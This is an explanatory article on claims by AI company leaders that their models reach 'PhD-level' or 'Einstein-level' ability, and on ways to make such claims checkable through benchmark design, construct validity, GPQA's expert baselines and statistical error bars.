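# Claims of PhD-level and Einstein-level AI, and how to judge whether they have been met

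## What AI company leaders have claimed

"PhD-level" and "Einstein-level" are informal labels for the intellectual ability of artificial intelligence systems. Executives of the companies that build these systems have used "PhD-level" since at least 2024, and they soon began comparing the systems to Nobel laureates, geniuses and Albert Einstein as well. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce new text, such as exam answers, software or mathematical proofs. No institution awards models a doctorate, which a university grants after examinations and a thesis, so "PhD-level" has meant different things depending on the speaker.

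A *PhD-level claim* is a claim that a model matches people with doctorates on some or all tasks. An *Einstein-level claim* is a claim that a model can make, or will soon make, discoveries comparable to those of the greatest scientists. Claims of "Nobel-level" or "genius" ability count as Einstein-level claims.

### From "specific tasks" to "anything"

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made an early and modest version of the claim at the start of June 2024, on stage with LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman at a Berggruen Salon in Los Angeles. Digital Trends' *GPT-5 to take AI forward in these two important ways* covered the event. Scott said that models of the same generation as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, could do as well as high school students on Advanced Placement exams. Early looks at the next generation suggested to him that future models could pass a PhD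 qualifying exam, which many doctoral students take before starting a thesis. He gave no year. The Decoder's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott says next-gen AI models could pass PhD qualifying exams* (2024) reported that he played the idea down almost at once: "It probably sounds like a bigger deal than it actually is." He thought a perfect score in AP biology did not yet prove that a model was useful.

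On 8 June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth's engineering school that she expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years (Larsen, 2024, *GPT-5 will have 'Ph.D.-level' intelligence*; summarised in Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She described GPT-3 as perhaps "toddler-level" and GPT-4 as more like a smart high-schooler. When her interviewer pressed for a date, she answered, "A year and a half, let's say", or about December 2025 (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*). She added that existing systems were already at human level in some tasks but not in many others.

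The claim originally had a limited scope and a date, but people repeating it soon dropped the limit. An X post embedded in Larsen's article said the next generation "will be PhD-level", without mentioning tasks. Larsen's headline applied the phrase to GPT-5, a model Murati doesn't name in the quoted remarks.

In September 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* set out the school-grade comparison as a scale. It ran from elementary school through high school to "College/master's-level AI", where the article placed GPT-4, and then to a PhD level that AI's fans and foes alike expected as soon as the following year. The article described PhD-level AI as more capable than Murati had, able to produce new ideas, make strategic decisions and apply expertise across fields. It also quoted a less enthusiastic opinion from the mathematician Terence Tao, who had compared working with o1, then OpenAI's newest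 model, to working with a "mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student".

Elon Musk made increasingly strong claims about Grok 4 during the livestream in which his company xAI introduced the model on 9 July 2025. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), he first called it smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines at once. A few minutes later he called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", and about a minute after that, "better than Ph.D. level". PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) quoted a more limited claim, that Grok 4 was better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions, "with respect to academic questions". Musk conceded that it might at times lack common sense and that it had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, which he said was "just a matter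 of time".

Musk also expected Grok to discover new and useful technologies no later than 2026, and maybe by the end of 2025. BGR's *Musk Unveils 'PhD-Level' Grok 4 AI Following Nazi Chatbot Uproar* (2025) quotes him as saying that it "might discover new physics next year". The first claim is a forecast but the second states only a possibility, which matters when judging later whether they were right.

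Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known PhD-level claim. On 6 August 2025 he told journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*. At the public launch the next day he spoke of "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", a line quoted by Tangermann in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. He also promised users a team of such experts in their pocket, according to the machine-made transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. His colleagues then showed scores in coding, mathematics, health and the interpretation of images. A presenter said the model had beaten most human experts on the image test.

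Altman's claim was in the present tense, so it has no deadline. Scott and Murati had made forecasts, which nobody could check until later. Musk and Altman described products that customers could use the same week.

Two OpenAI leaders, Murati and Altman, compared the same two models to different stages of education. Murati called GPT-3 a toddler and GPT-4 a high-schooler. Fourteen months later, BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quoted Altman as saying that GPT-3 had felt to him like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. Neither named a test that would settle the placement. The BBC article also quotes Musk's July claim as "better than PhD level in everything", but omits his qualification about academic questions.

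Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, publicly objected within weeks. He told the host David Friedberg at the All-In Summit, in an interview that The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025) dates to 13 September 2025, that some of DeepMind's competitors describe today's systems as "PhD intelligences". "I think that's nonsense," he said. According to Tangermann, Hassabis said the systems have some PhD-level capabilities but are not capable in general, and can still make mistakes in high school mathematics or simple counting when a question is put in a certain way. He also said they fall short of great scientists at spotting a pattern in one subject and applying it to another. He expected a system without such gaps to take another five to ten years and probably require one or two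 more breakthroughs.

Hassabis runs a rival laboratory, and his remark was partly a criticism of competitors. It is also closer to Murati's original claim than it sounds, because she had spoken of specific tasks, and he granted "some capabilities" while objecting to the word "anything".

### Laureates, Einstein and after

SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation eleven days later, on 24 September 2025, between Altman and David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing. They discussed *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in all areas. Altman called general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, perhaps the most beautiful thing humanity has ever figured out. He asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem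 of reconciling that theory with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reported that Deutsch agreed this would settle whether the system was a general intelligence. Altman did not forecast that any model would achieve it.

Fortune (2025) reported two dated forecasts alongside Altman's that same week. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believed that AI would beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, and Musk believed that it would surpass the smartest human in 2026.

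The Nobel Prize became the main yardstick at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Amodei told an audience there that models would reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in multiple fields within two years. Kahn quotes only the words "Nobel-level" and paraphrases the two-year timeline. The World Economic Forum's transcript of Amodei's session with Hassabis shows a slightly different claim. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked Amodei whether he stood by a forecast he had made in Paris the year before. She summarized it as predicting that, in 2026 or 2027, a model would be able to do any task a person can and would match Nobel laureates in many fields. Amodei replied that it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen,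 but he did not think the date would turn out to be "that far off". He could easily see it taking a few years and found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

The two versions have nearly the same deadline, the end of 2027 in one and January 2028 in the other, but they differ a lot in scope, since research in several scientific fields is a much smaller target than everything a human can do. Amodei also explained how he expects progress to speed up. Models that are good at writing code and at AI research help to build the next generation of models, which speeds up the one after. He acknowledged that this loop also depends on chip manufacture and training time, which AI cannot easily speed up.

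The headline of *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes to Amodei the claim that every AI cluster of the future will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that, if OpenAI was right, "more of the world's intellectual capacity" could sit inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. These statements no longer compare AI with a single PhD holder or laureate.

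Later in 2026 the leaders mostly stopped using human ranks such as "PhD-level". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in July that Altman thought AI had already reached the singularity, the threshold at which it surpasses humans. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the slogan quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company's president, Greg Brockman, was a little more guarded. When reporters asked whether the model could herald AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence, AI with an intellect beyond human capability, was arriving soon. He meant this as a warning, because he found it hard to imagine humanity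 keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) places his post just after Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

### Exams, jobs and discoveries

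A person with a doctorate has usually passed hard examinations, done several years of research and added something new to a field. One title covers all three because they usually go together in people, but a model could do one without the others. The claims above shift between the three, sometimes within a single speech.

Scott's comparison was about passing an expert's exam. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported that Musk made the same comparison when he credited Grok 4 with perfect scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and near-perfect results in every subject on the GRE, its counterpart for graduate school. This is the easiest kind of claim to check because exam questions are short and self-contained, and their answers are already known. That explains why companies show exam scores at launches.

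Altman's expert "in your pocket" would do at least part of an expert's job. The September 2024 Axios article likewise described AI as a new staff member who briefs the user on research every morning and never sleeps. Work of this kind takes days or months. The instructions are incomplete, part of the job is working out what needs to be done, and an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. Amodei also made a claim of this kind at Davos, where he said that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

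Musk's claims about new physics, Altman's about quantum gravity and Amodei's about Nobel-level research all concern discoveries that few experts could make, which is a different standard from PhD-level work. Most people with a doctorate never make such a discovery, so a model could do PhD-level work well without making one. In principle, a model could also make one great discovery and still be hopeless at the daily work. In a World Economic Forum session at Davos, Hassabis said that coming up with a question or theory in the first place is "much much harder" than solving a problem somebody has already posed, and called it the highest level of scientific creativity. He also pointed out that a computer can often verify code and mathematics, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may have to wait for an experiment.

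The same split runs through the definitions of AGI, so "the AGI era" can sound like plain fact to some listeners and absurd to others. OpenAI's mission statement, which Goldman quotes, sets a standard about jobs, defining AGI by systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn reports that Hassabis's definition covers every human cognitive ability, up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. A system could do every office job and still not meet that definition.

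### The vocabulary of the scores

Most of the evidence about these claims consists of test scores, and a few terms recur in arguments over them.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and with people. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which xAI featured at the Grok 4 launch. Experts in mathematics, physics, biology, the humanities and other subjects supplied difficult questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. One product can have several scores on the same test. BGR reported about 25% for Grok 4, while Engadget reported about 40%, and over 50% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several agents work on a problem together. To compare two scores, readers need to know which version of the model took the test and what help it had.

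The *answer key* is the set of reference answers that a benchmark counts as correct. If six compounds fit a certain formula but the key lists five, a model that answers six loses the mark, while one that repeats the question writer's mistake gains it. The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether a response matches the key. If the key has "0.5" and the model writes "1/2", a program that compares characters will mark it wrong, though a person would mark it right. A careless grader can also give credit wrongly, for instance by accepting a rambling answer that mentions the right number among three wrong ones.

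An *expert baseline* is the score that human specialists reach on the benchmark under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions. Suppose physicists score 70% on a set of questions with an hour for each and a search engine, but 45% with ten minutes and no search. A model that scores 60% is then above or below the experts, depending on which baseline is reported. The baseline also depends on who counts as a specialist, since a physicist answering biology questions is working outside their field.

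Models do not always give the same answer twice, so testers often let them try each question several times. *Mean@k* is the average accuracy over k separate attempts at each question. *Pass@k* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt. For example, if a model tries three questions four times each and gets the first right every time, the second once and the third never, it has five correct answers out of twelve, and its mean@4 is 42%. It answered two of the three questions correctly at least once, so its pass@4 is 67%.

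The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be very wide. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 10% chance per attempt therefore has about a 65% chance of solving a question at least once in ten tries. When wrong answers are easy to detect, as with a proof that a computer can check, pass@k may be the fair number to quote, because the user can discard the failures. A patient who asks one question and can't check the answer gets accuracy much closer to pass@1.

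A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If three models all score 100% on an AP biology exam, the exam cannot rank them or show whether next year's model is better. Humanity's Last Exam was far from saturated when it came out early in 2025. Most models scored in single digits at the time, according to Engadget, so Grok 4's results that July were a steep rise within months.

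*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well without understanding the material, like a student who saw the exam beforehand. Contamination can be unintentional. For example, a forum user might post a question with its worked solution, and the developer might later collect that page along with billions of others.

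The usual safeguard against memorised answers is to compare the exam's date with the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff of December 2024 cannot have memorised an exam written in March 2025, though it may find the answers if the testers let it search the web. Researchers can also set the cutoff before a famous discovery and test whether the model makes the discovery without help. Hassabis has proposed a test of this kind for Einstein-level ability.

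## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

"PhD-level" doesn't specify what a model has to do or how well, so no score can confirm or refute the claim. In *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a column for Dartmouth's student newspaper, Elliott wished that Murati's interviewer had asked what the phrase meant. Murati had not named a test. Elliott guessed that she meant a higher score on 448 multiple-choice questions, a description that fits GPQA, a graduate-level science exam.

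When a standard is vague, businesses can lower it and sceptics can raise it. Writing it down before the test makes both harder. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, complained that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise with a much lower standard than the public has in mind. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, recall that mastery of chess counted as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, after which people decided it had not been enough.

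### Seven things to fix

A checkable claim fixes the field, the task, the people who serve as the comparison, the conditions, the required reliability, the judge and the date. In one sentence:

> By *this date*, the model, working under *these conditions*, does *this task* in *this field* at least as well as *these people*, *this reliably*, according to *this judge*.

The way each blank is filled can change the verdict. "Physics" might mean answering exam questions, explaining a new paper or running an experiment for a year. The people used for comparison could be first-year doctoral students or professors. Conditions cover time, tools and human help. Help is the easiest to overlook, but a user who picks the best of ten answers, or redirects the model when it goes wrong, is doing part of the work. The required reliability determines whether mean@k or pass@k is the right measure. The judge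 might be an answer key, a panel of specialists or the company's own staff. Even a claim in the present tense needs a date, because a product can change while keeping the same name.

In Ng's proposed test for AGI, a judge designs a work experience lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and does not reveal it in advance. The computer and a skilled professional each get a machine with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The computer passes if it does the work as well as the professional. The proposal is careful to specify the judge, the conditions and the comparison, but it leaves open how many different jobs the computer must pass, and how often. This matters because a system that managed call-centre work might still fail at bookkeeping.

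In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, a systematized concept with an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the individual measurements. "PhD-level" is a background concept, an exam is an instrument, and each graded answer is a measurement. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, skipping the explicit definition. The seven-part sentence mostly supplies that definition, so people can debate whether it is a good one separately from whether the model met it.

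The table applies the procedure to Murati's forecast, as The Decoder recorded it, and to Altman's launch claim, as Tangermann quoted it. Entries in italics are only examples of how a tester might fill in what the speaker left open.

| | Murati, June 2024: "specific tasks" | Altman, August 2025: "anything, in any area you need" |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Open. *Organic chemistry* | All fields. *A sample that the developer did not choose* |
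| Task | Open. *Written questions at the level of a doctoral exam* | Talking to a user who needs an expert. *Answering questions and follow-ups* |
| People | Holders of a PhD. *Chemists with a doctorate in this branch* | "PhD-level" experts. *In each field, people with a doctorate in it* |
| Conditions | Open. *Two hours, no web search, no human help* | The product as sold. *Experts get the same time and search tools* |
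| Reliability | Open. *Average accuracy no lower than the chemists'* | Open. *In every field, errors no more frequent or serious than the experts'* |
| Judge | Open. *An answer key that outside chemists have checked* | Implicitly the user. *Specialists who don't know who wrote each answer* |
| Date | "A year and a half, let's say", so December 2025 | 7 August 2025, for GPT-5 |
| What could settle it | One good exam score could confirm it | One field of clear failure would refute it |

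The last row follows from how many tasks each claim covers. Murati's claim requires the model to do at least as well as people with doctorates on some task, so a single success proves it. Altman's requires the model to do so on every task, so a single failure disproves it.

Murati's version needs to be limited to tasks for which people normally need a doctorate. Otherwise, her forecast was already true when she made it, because a pocket calculator beats any mathematician at long division.

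Altman's version needs a rule about what counts as failure, since human experts also make mistakes. To fail, the model would have to do clearly worse than specialists over a fair sample of questions in some field, not just give one silly answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly warn against taking a bizarre mistake as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, but a system can be broadly intelligent and still not be an expert in "anything". Proving Altman right is much harder than proving him wrong, because a tester can check only a sample of fields. If a model fell short in a tenth of all fields, a random sample of twenty fields would include none of them about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

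### Two definitions on offer

The task is the hardest part of a claim to specify. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, tried to do so a month after GPT-5 launched, in *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He defined PhD-level intelligence as the "ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field." He thought knowing facts mattered little, because anyone can look them up. He based his definition on the oral exam in many PhD programmes, where examiners give the candidate a list of research papers and then ask questions about them.

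Fortnow tried it on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network. One showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not, so a reader had to work out how both could be right. He found the answers a little too technical for his liking, but thought the model would likely have passed. The trial was small: it had one examiner and covered one field, and no students answered the same questions for comparison. A commenter noted that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the apparent contradiction easier to resolve.

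A model meets Fortnow's definition if it can discuss other people's research well. It doesn't have to do any research, as Fortnow himself said. He had been unable to get a language model to make real progress on open questions, and concluded that the models could not replace PhD students. He was writing about the models of September 2025, but the definition would still not require research even if newer models could do it. One commenter proposed requiring an entity that can be directed to write a thesis. It would take a paper and a suggested generalisation, ask the clarifying questions a bright student would ask, and write up a theorem that a respectable journal would publish.

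Hassabis's standard requires both breadth and consistency. Windows Central quotes him as saying that general intelligence should mean "performing across the board at the PhD level". According to Analytics India Magazine, he also said that a true AGI shouldn't make the simple maths and counting mistakes he had complained of. A model could therefore pass Fortnow's oral exam in forty fields and still fail Hassabis's standard because it fell short in another field or miscounted. No human would pass either, since nobody has doctoral expertise in everything. Hassabis is defining general intelligence, not the doctorate, so a model could fail his test and still be as good as a PhD holder in that person's own subject. His standard also leaves "the PhD level" within each field undefined, so applying it requires a definition like Fortnow's or the commenter's.

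Both leave out much of what a doctorate involves. FlowingData (2025) quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who thinks a PhD requires tenacity but not exceptional intelligence. He accepted that models could be tenacious as long as somebody pays for the computing, but thought they lacked the ability to build an accurate picture of a research topic, correct it over time, and deal with facts that few people have come across or written about. A half-hour conversation about a finished paper tests very little of this.

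### Construct validity

A precise claim still needs a test, and the test may not measure what the claim is about. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They call such a thing a *construct* and look for evidence that test scores reflect it.

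*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several kinds of evidence that a test is valid, which an imaginary exam in "PhD-level physics" can illustrate. The exam has *face validity* if it looks like a test of physics at that level. It has *content validity* if it covers all the important parts of the subject, which an exam entirely about mechanics would not. It has *ecological validity* if it resembles the work physicists really do, and *predictive validity* if its scores predict how well candidates will do later. It has *convergent validity* if candidates who do well on it also do well on other physics tests, and *discriminant validity* if its scores agree less closely with scores on tests of other things, such as law or spelling.

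*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in holding that researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test score, not the test itself. The same exam score can therefore support a conclusion about a person but not about a model. A commenter on Fortnow's post noted that oral exams work for humans because humans can't remember large amounts of material without understanding it. A language model may be able to, in which case its good answers would be weaker evidence of understanding.

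Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, 32% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two reviewers read the same article, as they did for a sample, they agreed only moderately, and the review could miss benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

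Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, as their worked example. The phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. They judged the benchmark generally valid for grade-school maths, although scores fell markedly on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They were less confident about treating the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". PhD-level claims based on exam scores usually extrapolate much further from what was tested.

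### Is a benchmark's name the name of an ability?

The Oxford researcher Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, turned the question into statistics. The starting point is an equation that psychologists use for surveys and intelligence tests:

x = Lf + e

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden abilities, *L* records how strongly each test draws on each ability, and *e* is error specific to one test, such as confusing instructions. Two mathematics tests should draw on the same ability, and a geography test should draw on it less. If every test draws on a single ability about equally, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, even when the model clearly solves mathematics problems.

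Language models add a complication that human test-takers do not. They differ enormously in size, meaning the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns suspected that earlier studies which found one "general ability" had largely rediscovered size. The alternative, which the thesis calls the *structured capabilities model*, puts size into the equation:

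B′ = L(*w* log *n*) + E

*B′* holds all the models' scores, transformed to allow for an S-shaped rise from guessing towards a perfect score. *n* is the number of parameters, and *w* sets how much each ability grows with size. Size affects abilities, which in turn affect scores, with some error.

Kearns fitted both versions to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from logic to sarcasm. The traditional version produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. This factor had the largest weight on 15 of the 19 tasks and correlated with model size (R² = 0.47). The structured version produced three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of that variance. The first had the most weight on tasks such as counting objects and reading simple formulas, the second on tasks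 that need semantic intuition, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of things over many steps.

Kearns's results do not fully support the conclusion that the single general ability was an illusion produced by size. Size explains less than half of the dominant factor's variation (R² = 0.47), and controlling for it lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. A version with the S-shaped transformation but no size term also produced nearly the same three factors, so the transformation was probably the main reason the dominant factor split.

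The structured model also had a lower average error than the main existing method when predicting scores on tasks left out of the fitting (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The data come from contrived puzzles and from open models on a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, partly because it did not assess newer reasoning skills.

Despite these doubts, the three factors can still help a reader interpret a score. None of them matches the name of a single task. The "Geometric shapes" task, for example, drew about equally on the first two. A score of 90% on a benchmark called "PhD physics" therefore shows that the model answers questions like those on the benchmark. Before calling the result physics ability, a reader would want it to agree with results on other physics tests, and to agree less with results on tests of unrelated subjects.

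Current benchmarks meet that second condition only weakly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. So a model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI cautions that comparing old models with new ones inflates such correlations, since later models are better at almost everything.

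If one underlying ability drives all the scores, success in physics is evidence of success in chemistry, which could support sweeping claims. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "deep" possibility. In the "contingent" alternative, developers improve many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all, which produces much the same scores. The article slightly favours the contingent explanation because Anthropic's Claude models showed a distinct pattern, with strong results at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker ones in vision and advanced mathematics.

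In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a common factor explained 92% of the variance in models' scores on four benchmarks from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% once models specialised in reasoning arrived in September 2024. The two groups contained only eight and four models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Even a perfect correlation would not settle a PhD-level claim, because it compares models with one another and not with people. A model could rank first among models in both physics and law, yet perform as well as physicists but much worse than lawyers.

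### Is a doctorate a usable unit?

A more basic objection is that no restatement can make "PhD-level" checkable, because doctorates have too little in common. A doctorate in mathematics may rest on a single theorem, while one in history may rest on years of work in archives. Standards also differ within a subject. The commenter who proposed the thesis-writing definition conceded that it depends on the adviser, since a winner of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, might demand more than an incremental result.

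Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the objection a theoretical basis. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and argue that there are far too many goals and environments to rank everyone on one scale. Any ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, and equally plausible weightings would give very different rankings. They expect AI to combine superhuman skill in some areas with errors that few humans would make, so it would not match any single level on a scale of human intelligence.

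The best reply is that a checkable claim does not need a unit. In the seven-part sentence, the doctorate only picks out a group of people, and the group can serve as a comparison even if its members vary in ability. If 100 recent PhDs in organic chemistry take the same test as a model, their scores will differ, but the tester can still report that the model beat 60 of them. This is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel recommend, which is to tie judgements of ability to particular goals and environments.

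A drawback of this reply is that it produces a list of results for particular fields and tasks, which don't add up to a single "PhD level" that a model has or has not reached. The comparison will also be meaningless for some tasks. If chemists with doctorates write emails no more clearly than other educated people do, for example, there is no "PhD-level" standard for email, and the tester should name a different comparison group.

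## Reading graduate-level exam scores against human experts

When a PhD-level claim includes a number, it is usually a score on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and six colleagues created it, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Unlike most benchmarks, GPQA came with scores from specialists, so a company could say its model had beaten people with doctorates.

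"Google-proof" means that a web search does not reveal the answer. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from another testing company, includes an example about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The candidate has to choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a slightly blurred energy, and the blur is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. The constant is easy to look up, but the candidate has to know the physics to realize it is needed.

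### How GPQA was made

A specialist wrote each question and its answer. Two other specialists in the same field then tried to answer it, and the writer could revise it once, after the first had responded. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried, with full use of the web. The makers budgeted roughly half an hour for writing a question, fifteen minutes for each expert check and twenty for each non-expert check, or two hours of paid work. At an average of nearly $100 an hour, that is about $200 per question. The whole set cost around $120,000, not counting the lead organiser's salary.

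The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. They got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The expert validators scored 65%, which looks low for people answering questions in their own field. Some of the missing 35 points came from questions with wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording, and some came from experts making mistakes on good questions. To separate the two, the makers read all the experts' responses. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert had explicitly stated or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as correct adds about 9 points, a quarter of 35, and raises the score to 74%.

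The 74% figure estimates the share of questions that have an answer experts agree on. Nobody scored 74%, because the figure counts answers as correct if the people who got them wrong later recognised their mistakes. Models get no such credit, so 65% is the human figure to compare with a model's accuracy.

### The Diamond subset

Developers and testers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Vals AI adds the condition that no more than one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

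This is a sensible way to find good questions, but it makes the validators' own scores too high to use as a baseline. Suppose a collection has 1,000 questions, all of them sound and equally hard, and each validator has a 65% chance of answering any of them correctly. Both validators succeed on about 423 questions, and exactly one succeeds on 455. If a quarter of those 455 involve a demonstrable mistake, another 114 qualify. On the roughly 536 selected questions, the validators average 89%. Their average rises only because the rule selects for questions they happened to answer correctly, and on a new set of similar questions it would fall back to 65%.

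The real selection also removed faulty questions, so new specialists might well beat 65% on Diamond. The validators' results can't show by how much. Finding out requires testing new specialists who had no part in choosing the questions.

Sources often attribute figures for the full GPQA collection to its Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as the hardest 198 questions from GPQA, "where PhD experts achieve 65% accuracy" and skilled non-experts reach 34%. The 34% figure cannot be a Diamond score. If at most one non-expert in three answered each Diamond question correctly, their average on Diamond is at most 33.3%.

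### o1 against recruited PhD holders

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) announced that o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. With one attempt at each question, o1 answered 77.3% of GPQA Diamond correctly. OpenAI recruited a new panel of PhD holders for the launch, and they scored just under 70%.

o1's scores varied widely by subject: 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the panel's score in each subject, nobody can tell whether o1 beat the chemists. The overall score also depended on how many questions came from each subject. If the three subjects had counted equally, o1 would have scored 75.6%.

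OpenAI wrote that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was more proficient at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". This is similar to Murati's claim three months earlier, which covered "specific tasks". Altman's claim for GPT-5 the following August was much broader, covering "anything".

### How much noise 198 questions leave

A lead of about 7.5 points might be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an exam's questions as a sample from an endless supply of similar questions that somebody could have written. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on this sample and the score on the whole supply. For right-or-wrong questions, it is

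SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

where *s* is the score and *n* the number of questions. With 198 questions, o1's 77.3% has a standard error of 3.0 points and the panel's 70% has one of 3.3. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 3.3²), or 4.4 points, so o1's lead was about 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least 1.96 before they call a difference statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point behind the panel to 16 points ahead.

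But o1 and the panel took the same exam, and Miller recommends using that fact. A *paired* comparison looks at the difference on each question, which removes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set. Its standard error is

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of question scores. If *r* were 0.25, o1's lead would just reach significance, and at 0.5 it would be 2.4 standard errors. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, because they tend to agree on which questions are hard. Models and people may agree less. o1 found chemistry much harder than physics, and there's no obvious reason why chemists should find chemistry questions harder than physicists find physics questions.

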